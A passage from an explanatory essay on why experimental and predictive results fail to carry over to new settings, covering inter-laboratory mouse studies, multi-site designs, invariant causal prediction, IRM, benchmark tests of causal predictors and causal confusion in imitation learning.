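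Large strain differences were more dependable. In a later study by Wahlsten and others, which MacKay and Anholt also describe, strain strongly affected every behaviour, and the differences persisted across places and decades. The part of the strain effect that changed with the environment averaged 17% of the main effect for activity and 18% for alcohol preference. A change of that size could erase a small difference between two strains, but not a large one.

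### The smell of the experimenter

Matching laboratories is difficult partly because nobody knows everything that affects a mouse. McGill University's *The scent of a man* (2014) describes a test of the experimenter's presence, an influence that pain researchers had suspected but never tested. A team led by Robert Sorge and Jeffrey Mogil injected mice and rats in the ankle, then either stayed in the room or left. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* reports that the animals showed about 40% less pain when a man stayed than when a woman did.

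A T-shirt that a man had worn the night before had the same effect, so the animals were responding to smell. The smell stressed them about as much as 15 minutes' confinement in a tube, and stress temporarily dulls pain. In the team's older data, mice had also seemed less sensitive to pain when men tested them.

The experimenter's sex may not be the whole explanation. *Remote automated delivery of mechanical stimuli coupled to brain recordings* (2025) compared two researchers, a man and a woman, and this time the woman had the larger effect. Male mice reacted more strongly to touch than females did when she was in the room, but not when the man was there or nobody was. With only two researchers, the experiment cannot separate the effect of their sex from that of other differences between them. But a scientist who had used only the woman could have reported a sex difference in pain that another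 laboratory would not find.

### Two correct experiments that disagree

Suppose that two laboratories test the same painkiller. Each flips a coin to decide which mice get it, then times how long the mice lick a sore paw. A woman does all the testing in laboratory A. A man does it in laboratory B, where stress has already dulled the pain. These figures are invented:

| | Licking without the drug | Licking with the drug | Reduction |
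|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 100 seconds | 60 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Laboratory B | 60 seconds | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |

Both results are right, and neither laboratory has a confounder, because each chose which mice got the drug by coin flip. The experimenter is an effect modifier that does not vary within either laboratory.

The experimenter would be a confounder if, within one laboratory, the man tested all the treated mice and the woman tested all the others. Even a drug with no effect would then seem to cut licking from 100 seconds to 60. Flipping a coin to decide whether each mouse gets the drug, regardless of who tests it, prevents this error, but it does not make laboratory A's result apply in laboratory B.

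In general,

reduction in a laboratory = Σₘ reduction(m) × P(m)

Here m is the experimenter, reduction(m) is the reduction the drug produces when m does the testing, and P(m) is the share of the tests that m does. A laboratory where the man and the woman each did half the tests would find an average reduction of 22.5 seconds. In A, P(woman) is 1, so A's data contain no information about the drug's effect when a man is present. Testing another thousand mice in A would make the estimate of 40 seconds more precise, but would not move it closer to 22.5 or to 5.

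Some disagreements of this kind depend on whether researchers compare effects in seconds or as percentages. A drug that cut licking by 40% in both laboratories would reduce it by 40 seconds in A but only 24 in B. The invented drug's effects differ as percentages too, since it cuts licking by 40% in A but only 8% in B.

### The case against uniform conditions

Animal researchers usually keep conditions as uniform as they can, using mice of one strain and age with identical cages and food. This reduces variation in the results, so an experiment needs fewer animals to detect an effect, which is also an ethical advantage. Hanno Würbel, who studies animal welfare at the University of Bern, and several colleagues have argued that this practice makes results less general. It holds every effect modifier at one value within a laboratory, but that value differs between laboratories because no one can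 fully match their noise, smells, staff and microbes. A strictly standardised experiment may therefore give a very precise estimate of an effect that exists only in the laboratory where the researchers measured it.

Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues tested this argument by simulation in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018). They collected 50 published experiments in which researchers had cooled rodents after a stroke. On average, cooling reduced the damaged area of the brain by 47.8%. They then simulated 100,000 studies, each time picking one of the experiments at random and generating 12 treated and 12 untreated animals with the same averages and spread as the real ones. To imitate larger collaborations, they divided the 24 animals among two, three or four of the experiments.

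| Laboratories sharing 24 animals | 95% interval contains the average effect | Study misses the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, so the single-laboratory studies did very badly. Using more animals in one laboratory made this worse. A simplified formula shows why. If k laboratories share N animals equally, half of them treated,

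variance of the estimated effect = τ²/k + 4σ²/N

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between laboratories and σ is the standard deviation between similar animals. More animals reduce only the second term. Suppose τ is 20 seconds of licking and σ is 25. With 24 mice in one laboratory, the typical error is about 22 seconds, but the researchers will calculate about 10, because their own mice tell them nothing about τ. With 240 mice they will calculate about 3, and the real figure will still be about 20. Spreading just 24 mice over four laboratories brings it down to about 14.

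Voelkl and colleagues found the same pattern for 12 other treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. But their simulation may exaggerate the benefit of a planned collaboration, because the original experiments used different strains and sometimes different species. They also counted a study as wrong if its interval missed the average over all laboratories, even if the result was correct for its own laboratory. That standard seems fair for stroke research, since a treatment that works in only one laboratory is of no use to patients.

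Critics of multi-laboratory studies are right to worry about sample size. Dividing 12 animals among three laboratories instead of keeping them in one raised the share of missed effects from 30% to 36%. Voelkl and colleagues therefore recommend the design only if the experiment would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a single laboratory. They answer the ethical objection by arguing that a small standardised study wastes its animals if nobody can reproduce the result.

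### Varying conditions inside one laboratory

Working with other laboratories is expensive and slow, and researchers may not want to share ideas they hope to patent. Voelkl and co-authors (2020) proposed that single laboratories should deliberately vary the conditions in their own experiments. For example, half the mice might be older or live in more stimulating cages. Randomisation still works if the researchers assign the treatment at random within each condition.

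So far the results are disappointing. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) varied the age and cage furnishings of mice in several laboratories. This tended to make results more alike, but too weakly to offset the differences between laboratories.

In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues tested another source of variation, the site where the mice were bred. Six laboratories each studied one group of mice from a single breeding site and another group from the five other sites. Measurements varied no more within the mixed groups than within the single-site groups, and results differed between laboratories just as much for both. The breeding site explained 4.0% of the variation in 14 measurements, while the laboratory explained 11.2%,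 even though the same woman tested all 308 mice with the same equipment. The experiment had no treatment, so it shows how laboratories change the animals but not how they change the effect of a drug.

Deliberate variation helps only if the researchers vary something that matters, and they usually have to guess what that is. Using several laboratories avoids the guess, because everything that differs between them varies at once. A statistical alternative is to widen a single laboratory's margin of error to allow for how much effects usually vary between laboratories. Voelkl and colleagues point out that reliable estimates of this variation are not available for most kinds of animal study.

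### Multi-laboratory results from 2025 and 2026

In *Laboratory conditions matter*, Mallien, Munk and colleagues (2026) asked whether mice do better alone or in groups. They sent littermates to four laboratories. Each laboratory kept 12 males alone and 20 in groups of four, and the same numbers of females. The mice were assigned to live alone or in groups at random. All the experimenters were women, so the experimenter's sex could not cause differences between the laboratories.

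Housing had little consistent effect across the laboratories, but there were large differences between them. One test measured how long mice floated motionless in water. Averaged over all the mice, living alone made almost no difference (0.07 standard deviations). Among males, it changed the floating time by 0.95 standard deviations at one laboratory and by 0.83 in the opposite direction at another. Either laboratory alone could have published a statistically significant result, and the two papers would have contradicted each other. Fighting also varied, with wounds found on 55% of the males in groups at one laboratory and on none at the other three.

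Mallien and colleagues conclude that each institution has to find out for itself which housing suits its mice. But their results for single laboratories are less certain than they look, because for most measures they treated each mouse as an independent case. The 20 grouped males at each laboratory lived in only five cages, and the cage explained 42% of the variation in body weight.

Results from insect experiments can also fail to carry over to another laboratory. Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, repeated three experiments in three laboratories. In one, they starved sawfly larvae for a few hours and measured how long the larvae played dead after being dropped. Across all the experiments, 83% of the repeats reproduced the statistical result, but only 66% reproduced the size of the effect.

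Strict standardisation has worked better for worms. The *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (2025) tests whether drugs lengthen worms' lives. Its three laboratories made what it calls a "monumental effort" to follow identical procedures. Differences between the laboratories accounted for only 2% of the variation in lifespan, while differences between trials in the same laboratory accounted for 15%. Something that even these procedures do not control therefore changes from one trial to the next, and repeating an experiment at different times may be an easy way to include it.

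How researchers measure behaviour also affects whether results agree across laboratories. Saul, Bratcher-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing variability in preclinical research*, returned to the design of the 1999 experiment, using three strains at three sites, but filmed the mice in their home cages for 21 days. Gilland (2025), in *Fostering Replicability in Preclinical Research*, reports that strain explained over 80% of the variation in activity when the researchers averaged it over 24 hours. Strain differences were clearest early in the night, when mice are active, and the data were noisiest during working hours. This suggests that short daytime tests with people around caused some of the earlier disagreement. But activity is only one behaviour, and Gilland's employer, the Jackson Laboratory, makes the camera system.

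Some treatment effects do carry over. *Interlaboratory clinical chemistry parameter variation in seven-day acute hydrazine toxicity studies* (2025) compared blood tests on rats from five drug companies. The untreated rats' values differed between sites, but a toxic dose of hydrazine, a chemical that damages the liver, produced a consistent pattern of changes at every site. In a stroke project involving six laboratories, one treatment, uric acid, passed the threshold for success the researchers had set. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (2026) also describes what the project required, including shared ethics applications, video training and central certification of staff. That much organisation makes sense for a treatment that may soon go to patients, but not for every early experiment.

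### When one change alters several things

Even in the original laboratory, a randomised experiment measures the effect of everything the experimenter changed, which may be more than they meant to change.

In the online essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* (2022), John Wentworth gives an example from a former job at a start-up. The company wanted more visitors to complete its sign-up pages, so it ran A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that show different versions of a page to different visitors. Some changes, such as swapping the order of two screens, raised or lowered the share who clicked through by about 10%. The team concluded that visitors cared more about the content of one screen than the other.

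Another possible explanation later emerged from the server logs. During busy periods the site took seconds to respond, and many visitors gave up. Swapping the screens had put an extra screen ahead of the slow one, which hid some of the delay. In the essay, a 0.3-second delay cuts clicks by 30%, and a delay of several seconds cuts them by more than 80%. According to a footnote, Wentworth invented these figures and remembers only that delay mattered far more than anything else the team had tested.

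Delay was on the causal path in these tests, like the movement of the questioner's head in the tests of Hans. It was not a confounder, because it had no influence on which version a visitor saw. The new order did bring in more sign-ups on that site, but the explanation was wrong. The error would matter once the company bought a faster server or designed its next site around what it thought visitors liked to read.

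An experiment can separate the two explanations by varying order and delay independently. The company could have tested each order of the screens with and without an artificial delay before the second screen. If order had made no difference when the delay was the same, the company could have concluded that content did not matter.

Wentworth also noticed that the team had wrongly treated each visitor as independent, when everyone who arrived during a busy period faced the same delay. A version that happened to get more of its visitors at quiet times would look better even if it wasn't, and the usual calculation would make the difference look statistically significant. The same problem arises with mice that share a cage.

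Group housing also changes several things at once. It gives a mouse company and warmth, but it may expose the mouse to attack. In a laboratory where the males fight, group housing is in practice a different treatment, which could be one reason the four laboratories disagreed.

### Measuring many variables

Wentworth draws two "laws of experiment design" from the website tests. The first is that "you are not measuring what you think you are measuring". The second is that measuring enough different things may reveal what an experiment is really measuring. Wentworth therefore dislikes experiments that answer a single yes-or-no question and prefers instruments that produce a lot of information, such as microscopes and server logs. He contrasts Jenner's trial of the first vaccine, which led to no other vaccine for almost a century, with Pasteur's work with a microscope, which soon led to several.

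Wentworth's first law is too strong. Wentworth accepts that some experiments measure what their designers intended, but says that people usually know the results of those beforehand. The Women's Health Initiative is a counterexample. It tested a yes-or-no question about hormone tablets and heart disease, randomisation dealt with the confounders, and the answer contradicted what most doctors expected. The law is more useful as a warning about explanations, because the trial showed what the tablets did to the women who took part but not how they did it.

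Some theory supports the second law. A correlation between two variables does not show what causes what, but measuring a third can sometimes rule out some explanations. Suppose that heavy traffic and large images are each correlated with slow pages but not with each other, and that among slow pages, those with light traffic tend to have large images. This pattern fits traffic and images each causing delay, but not delay causing both, since traffic and image size would then be correlated overall. This reasoning assumes, among other things, that no two effects cancel out exactly.

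A reader who reviewed Wentworth's essay objected that the more variables researchers measure, the more of them will correlate with the outcome by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 variables unrelated to the outcome will produce about five false positives, and the probability of at least one is over 99%. Jaric and colleagues allowed for this when they compared the variation in mixed and uniform groups 84 times. They found one significant difference, but did not treat it as a discovery because chance alone would produce about four. They also applied a stricter threshold, 5% divided by the number of comparisons, and found no significant differences.

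The advice is still sound, but the objection limits what a long list of measurements can establish. Searching through logs is a good way to find a possible cause, such as delay, which a new experiment can then test by changing only that factor. Stricter thresholds also make small effects harder to detect, so the search works best when the cause has an effect as large as that of the delay in Wentworth's story.

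Measuring more also cannot reveal the effect of something that never varies. Laboratory A could record the temperature, the noise and every movement of its mice without learning what happens when a man does the testing. Even several laboratories may be too few to show which difference matters. Mallien and colleagues listed many differences between their four sites, and one site often gave unusual results. It was the only one with filter tops on its cages, it could not use the same size of cage as the others, and its bedding was so good for building nests that the mice hardly needed the cotton provided. Any of these differences, or one that nobody recorded, could have caused the unusual results.

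## Do models built on causes predict better in new settings?

Differences between laboratories make it harder to reach a single answer, but they also show which relations stay the same under changes that no single laboratory could have tested. Some researchers search for causes by looking for these stable relations. Many also hope that a model built only on causes will keep working in settings where nobody has tried it.

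Warm weather increases sales at an ice cream kiosk in a park, and sales increase the number of wrappers in the park's bins, so temperature and the wrapper count both help predict sales. If the park starts emptying its bins at noon, the wrapper count predicts sales poorly. People still buy more ice cream on warm days, so a forecast based on temperature alone works as before.

### What the theory guarantees

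Under certain conditions, P(outcome | direct causes) provably stays the same when someone changes any variable other than the outcome. The model must include every direct cause, although it can omit causes that are unrelated to the recorded ones and vary in the same way everywhere. The new setting must not change how the outcome responds to its causes, as it would if the kiosk doubled its prices. The model must also have learned the right relation for the values that occur in the new setting, and sales records from days between 15 and 25 degrees do not show what happens at 40.

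A further result concerns the worst case. As Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, the predictor based on causes is the one that minimises

max over Q of E_Q[error]

Here E_Q is the average error under the probability distribution Q, and Q ranges over every distribution that could result from setting the predictors to any values.

Protection against the worst case can be expensive on ordinary days. Measure the kiosk's temperature, sales and wrappers as differences from their usual values, and suppose that

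sales = temperature + a
wrappers = sales + b

where a and b are unrelated random numbers that average zero and have a variance (average squared size) of 1. A forecast from temperature alone has an average squared error of 1. Averaging temperature and wrappers gives a forecast with an error of only 0.5. If the bins become less reliable and the variance of b rises to v, the error of the second forecast becomes (1 + v)/4. The seller therefore gains by ignoring the wrappers only if v exceeds 3. But if somebody tips a lorryload of wrappers into the bins, there is no limit to how wrong the second forecast can be.

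### Invariant causal prediction

An invariant predictor is a prediction rule whose relation to the outcome stays the same across the settings examined. The theory implies that a rule based on all the direct causes is invariant. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) worked backwards from invariance to look for causes. Their method tests whether each possible set of predictors, including the empty set, has the same relation to the outcome in every setting. It reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

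Suppose the kiosk's owner has records from two towns. The equations above hold in both, but the variance of temperature is 1 in town A and 4 in town B. With plenty of data, the best forecasts from each set of variables would be:

| Variables used | Weights in A | Weights in B | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
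| Wrappers | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | No |
| Temperature and wrappers | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets pass, and temperature is the only variable in both, so the method reports temperature as a cause. It leaves out wrappers, even though the forecast that uses them is invariant in these two towns. In a third town with erratic bin collections, where b had a variance of 9, the best weights would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the last set would also fail.

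Real data are noisy, so the method applies a statistical test to each set. If the threshold is 5%, the true set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, every variable common to all the passing sets is a direct cause. The method therefore wrongly labels a variable a cause at most 5% of the time, provided its assumptions hold.

The method needs data from settings that differ in useful ways. With only one setting, the empty set of predictors passes the test, so the method identifies no causes. Peters and colleagues proved that, for linear relations, a separate intervention on each predictor is enough to find all the direct causes, and that two settings are sometimes enough. Researchers don't need to know which variables changed, but they must not define the settings by the outcome, for instance by separating days with good sales from days with bad ones.

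A hidden confounder, or a change in how the outcome responds to its causes, can make every set of variables fail the method's test. The method then gives no result, which is safer than a wrong answer but not very useful. The number of sets also doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give over a million sets.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One setting was 160 samples of normal yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To predict what a gene affects, they left out the data from the strain lacking that gene. Of the eight predictions they could check, six were right, while random guesses would be right about 9% of the time. None of the other methods got more than two of its top eight right. When they relaxed the requirement for how well a model had to fit, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were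 right. These results are good evidence that the method can find causes, but they don't test whether models built on those causes forecast better in new settings.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching through sets of variables makes little sense for photographs. No single pixel causes a picture to show a cow, and a photograph has far too many pixels to try every combination. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed training a model to find invariant features for itself. Their method, IRM, looks for a description of the input for which the same final prediction rule is best in every training setting. In practice it minimises

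Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the model's prediction, Rₑ(Φ) is its average error in setting e, and w is a number that multiplies every prediction. If making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in a setting, the slope of the error with respect to w is not zero and a penalty is added. λ sets the penalty's weight.

For the kiosk, a rule fitted to the wrappers from both towns together would have a weight of about 0.78. IRM would penalize this rule because its forecasts would improve if they were 14% smaller in town A and 7% larger in town B. IRM would not penalize the temperature rule or the rule that averages temperature and wrappers, and it would choose between them by error, selecting the average because the average has the lower error. It could detect that the wrappers are unreliable only with data from a town with different bin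 collections.

Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM allows the outcome to be more erratic in one setting than another. If unpredictable school trips made sales more erratic in town B, invariant causal prediction would reject temperature because the forecast errors would vary more there. IRM would keep it because the best forecast from temperature would still be the same in both towns.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it was below five, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training setting and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

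| Training method | Right in training settings | Right in the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, with the colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM avoided most of the drop in accuracy even though nobody had specified colour as the problem. But the researchers had made colour more informative than shape and then reversed its relationship to the label, which is about as favourable a test of IRM as one could design. The last row also shows that a developer who already suspected colour would do better to remove it than to use IRM.

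For linear relations, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that an invariant rule carries over to new settings if there are enough different training settings, and that the number required grows with the number of variables. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which people use for images. Nastl and Hardt mention later work that identified major failures of IRM. They also report that two of its four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, used collections of images to compare many methods for coping with new settings and found none that systematically beat ordinary training.

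### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the broader hypothesis directly on 16 tasks with data in tables, such as predicting a person's income, whether someone votes, or whether a patient has high blood pressure. Each data set came from several settings. In the diabetes task, for example, the settings were racial groups.

The researchers sorted the variables by consulting published research and, for some tasks, a doctor. They counted a variable as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to influence it. A wider "arguably causal" group added variables with a plausible effect on the outcome and variables that might be both cause and effect. For diabetes, the causal variables were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis.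 The researchers classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

They trained about 42,000 models of many kinds and chose the best ones by their accuracy in the training setting. In all 16 tasks, models using every variable were the most accurate in both the training and the new settings, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal variables came next, and those using only the strictly causal variables came last. Models using every variable also tended to lose less accuracy in the new setting than the causal models did. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they gave nearly every patient the same prediction.

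In all five tasks that included variables known to be effects of the outcome, adding those variables to the causal ones made predictions in new settings more accurate. The hypothesis that models built on causes predict better in new settings implies the opposite. IRM, a specialized method, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables in the eight tasks with enough training settings to use it. Another specialized method, invariant causal prediction, selected any variables as causes in only one of six tasks.

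The results from the strict lists are weak evidence against the theory, because the theory requires a model to include all the direct causes. For two tasks on hospital patients, the researchers counted only five of 7,491 variables as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. The wider lists are a fairer test, but some leave out almost nothing. For sepsis, 39 of the 40 variables were arguably causal, so comparing a model that uses those 39 with one that uses all 40 is a poor test of whether dropping non-causal variables helps.

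But the main result does not depend on classifying every variable correctly. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of the variables for each task, and in 15 tasks no subset clearly beat the full set. The exception was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. A few subsets did better in new schools, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding numbers. That skill is an obvious cause of whether the pupil answers correctly, and the researchers could not explain the result.

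They claimed only to have shown that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, not to have refuted the theory. One reason is that the effect of a cause often varies. They mention research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Another possible explanation is that some settings differ only in how common each kind of person is, which is called a covariate shift. The best rule using all the variables is then the best in every setting, and leaving any out can only lose information.

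### When a hidden confounder shifts

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) gave a different explanation in *When Shift Happens*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They argued that hidden confounders are common in such data and that their frequency varies between settings, which changes even the relation between a cause and the outcome.

Suppose states give food stamps, a benefit for buying groceries, partly on the basis of income. A recent job loss lowers a household's income and makes the household more likely to apply, but the data do not record job losses. Among low-income households, 60% of those with a recent job loss receive food stamps, compared with 20% of the others. In one state, half of low-income households have recently lost a job, so 40% of low-income households receive food stamps. In another, where a large factory has closed, 90% have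 recently lost a job, so 56% receive food stamps. Low income has the same effect in both states, but a model trained on income in the first state would predict that 40% of low-income households in the second receive food stamps, which is 16 percentage points too low.

Suppose the data also show who receives unemployment benefit. The benefit does not cause anyone to get food stamps, but it can stand in for the missing record of job losses. If it perfectly identified who had lost a job, a model using it would predict 60% and 20% in both states. Removing it because it isn't a cause would make the model less reliable.

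Reddy and colleagues expressed the argument with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the same quantity once C is known. Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the prediction, φ the features the model extracts from its input and E the setting. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

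The left side measures how much the prediction reveals about the outcome. The first term on the right measures how much the features reveal about it within each setting. The two brackets account for differences between settings, and the last term is the information in the features that the prediction does not use.

This formula is correct. The paper then argues that when a hidden confounder shifts, the brackets cancel if the recorded variables are either all causes or all effects of the outcome. That would leave

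I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

so a good model should learn the relations particular to each setting instead of looking only for invariant ones.

The second formula does not hold in general. The two brackets are equal, because each equals I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | E). The proof relies on one being zero or more and the other zero or less, so both would have to be zero, and often they aren't. For example, one town might be almost always sunny and another almost always dull, with people in both wearing shorts and eating ice cream on nearly every sunny day and hardly ever otherwise. Clothes then predict ice cream very well across the two towns together but give almost no information about it within either, so the second formula would wrongly put the predictive information near zero. The same error occurs if shorts have a small effect of their own on whether people eat ice cream.

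A simulation in the paper supports the argument about stand-ins, which does not need that formula. The outcome rose with a recorded variable within every setting, but a hidden confounder made it fall with that variable in the pooled data. An ordinary model and IRM both learned the wrong direction. Adding each setting's average of the recorded variable corrected the direction, and adding a stand-in for the confounder made predictions more accurate.

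The evidence that hidden confounding explains the results on real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured differences between settings in eight of the benchmark data sets and treated them as signs of a shifting confounder. But states with different food stamp rules would also show such differences without any confounder. Some of the measurements also cannot be right, because the estimated change in the relation between predictors and outcome was about 1.9 to 2.1 for seven data sets, and a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

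Their average accuracies in new settings do show where the benefit of extra variables came from:

| Model | Causal only | Arguably causal | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the first two models, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal variables. Adding the rest made little difference and made the neural network slightly worse. The researchers chose the models' training options at random for these averages, so IRM might do better with careful tuning.

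A more direct test for hidden confounding would compare observing a variable with setting it. If x affects y and nothing confounds them, P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). With a confounder, observing and setting generally give different results, both from x to y and from y to x. Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024) used this difference to measure confounding in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*. Their measure requires data from settings where the right variables changed and others did not, which researchers often lack.

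### Choosing variables for each setting

A stand-in can also fail. If the second state pays unemployment benefit months late, the benefit no longer shows who has just lost a job. Zuo and Wang, whose simulation of such a failure appeared earlier, developed a method for deciding when to keep a stand-in. The method uses all the training data to fit a separate predictor for each set of variables. It learns from many training settings how each predictor's accuracy depends on the averages, spreads and correlations of the variables. In a new setting, it calculates these summaries, which require no outcomes, and uses them to choose a predictor.

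In their simulation, the method learned to drop a stand-in when extra noise made the stand-in vary much more than the recorded cause did. The method beat both always keeping the stand-in and always dropping it. It could not learn this unless at least one training setting had disrupted the stand-in.

Some pairs of shifts look identical in the summaries. Suppose the kiosk's owner doesn't know how many people visit the park and uses the number of parked cars as a stand-in. One summer the number of cars starts to vary more from day to day. The car count is now a better guide to sales if the number of visitors also varies more, but a worse one if a concert hall has opened nearby and its audience parks there. Zuo and Wang show that two such changes can leave exactly the same probabilities for all the recorded predictors, so no method that uses only those predictors can choose correctly in both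 cases. The owner would have to know about the concert hall or check the car counts against recent sales.

The results on real data are modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as a setting. Their method had an average squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A model that adjusted the weight of every variable to the day's weather summary had the lowest error, 30.4.

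That flexibility can make predictions worse when a new setting is unusual. In a second test, on income in American states, the differences between the methods were very small. But with one simple kind of summary, the flexible model's squared error in Alaska was 24.1, versus 0.8 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. For this test, Zuo and Wang used a version of their method that can only shrink the weights in one shared predictor, and its squared error was 0.9.

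### Are the shifts in the benchmarks severe enough?

The hypothesis is about large changes, but the changes in the 16 tasks are mostly moderate. In the four tasks that Nastl and Hardt show in detail, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points in the new setting. With ordinary training on the coloured digits, it fell by 70 points. Nastl and Hardt's simulations confirmed that a shift has to be strong before the causal variables give the best predictions, as in the example of the kiosk's wrappers. Zuo and Wang cite an argument by Salaudeen and others that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave non-causal associations intact.

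The results are therefore good evidence against dropping non-causal variables by default when a model moves to another state or a similar group of people, but they don't show that a model can safely rely on those variables after a drastic change. Nastl and Hardt reply that advocates of causal methods should produce real data sets where their methods work, a reasonable request after a decade of research on invariance.

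Dropping a variable makes most sense when there is a specific reason to expect that its link to the outcome will break. For example, a hospital may be about to replace the scanner that leaves a mark on its images, or people may start to manipulate a variable once they learn that a model uses it. Without such a reason, dropping the variable gives up accuracy to guard against a change that may never happen. The remaining variables also have to predict well enough to be useful.

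Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may prove useful for the pneumonia problem, because sending patients home is a much larger change than moving between similar hospitals. But restricting the model to causes would not solve the problem. Asthma affects a patient's chance of survival, partly through the care it leads to, so the model would still include asthma and could still rate patients with asthma as safe to send home.

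## AI systems trained on recorded behaviour and text

Nastl and Hardt could sort the variables in their tables into causes and effects, but nobody can do this for the video or web pages from which a program learns to drive or write. Developers train such a program to predict what a person did next or which word came next, and then use it to act. Much of the early work on whether these programs mistake associations for causes concerned imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by predicting an expert's actions from records of what the expert saw.

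### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two programs that learn from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings, the driver is usually braking when the light is on, so the first program learns to brake when the light is on. It does well on held-out recordings, where the same link holds. But when the program drives, the light comes on only if the program brakes, and the program brakes only if the light is on, so it does not stop for a pedestrian. The second program cannot see the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

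*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies the hazard on the road as the confounder. The hazard made the driver brake a moment ago, which turned on the brake light, and it makes the driver keep braking now. Once the program is driving, its braking determines whether the light is on, so the link between the light and the driver's continued braking in the recorded data no longer holds.

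Besides giving the brake light illustration, de Haan and colleagues ran experiments on five simple control tasks and video games. They added the player's previous action to what the program could see, for instance as a small number in the corner of the Pong screen. Programs with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as programs without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better but played worse. In an earlier driving experiment in the computer game GTA V, also reported in the paper, some programs received the car's recent path as well as the view from above. They too predicted the expert better, but they drove only about half as far as programs without the path and had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4, though the numbers varied widely.

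*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions a paper that instead attributed such failures to a covariate shift caused by feedback. On this view, a program's small mistakes take it into situations that the expert never encountered, so it hasn't learned what to do in them. A car can have both problems. Covering the dashboard would solve only the first, while recordings of an expert recovering from mistakes would help with the second.

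AI systems trained on recorded behaviour still fail in new settings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* lists driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their movements to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Each case has so far needed its own fix. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do while the program acts, but this takes a lot of the expert's time.

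### Finding the right variables by trial

De Haan and colleagues looked for a cheaper remedy. If a program sees n variables and each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The researchers trained one network to act on any of these sets by switching variables off at random during training:

action = f(x₁g₁, …, xₙgₙ; g₁, …, gₙ)

Here xᵢ is the value of a variable, and gᵢ is 1 if the variable is switched on and 0 if it is off. They then let the network play with different sets and fitted a simple formula to the results:

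score ≈ b + w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ

A variable that helps the program play gets a positive weight, and a misleading one, such as the previous action, gets a negative weight. The search tries promising sets of variables more often, so it does not have to test all 2ⁿ sets.

In two tasks, getting a weak car up a hill and making a simulated robot hop, the new method found the right variables after tens of trial runs. Another method that also learned by acting needed about 1,500 runs to do as well with the hopping robot. In Pong, the new method matched programs that were never given the misleading number.

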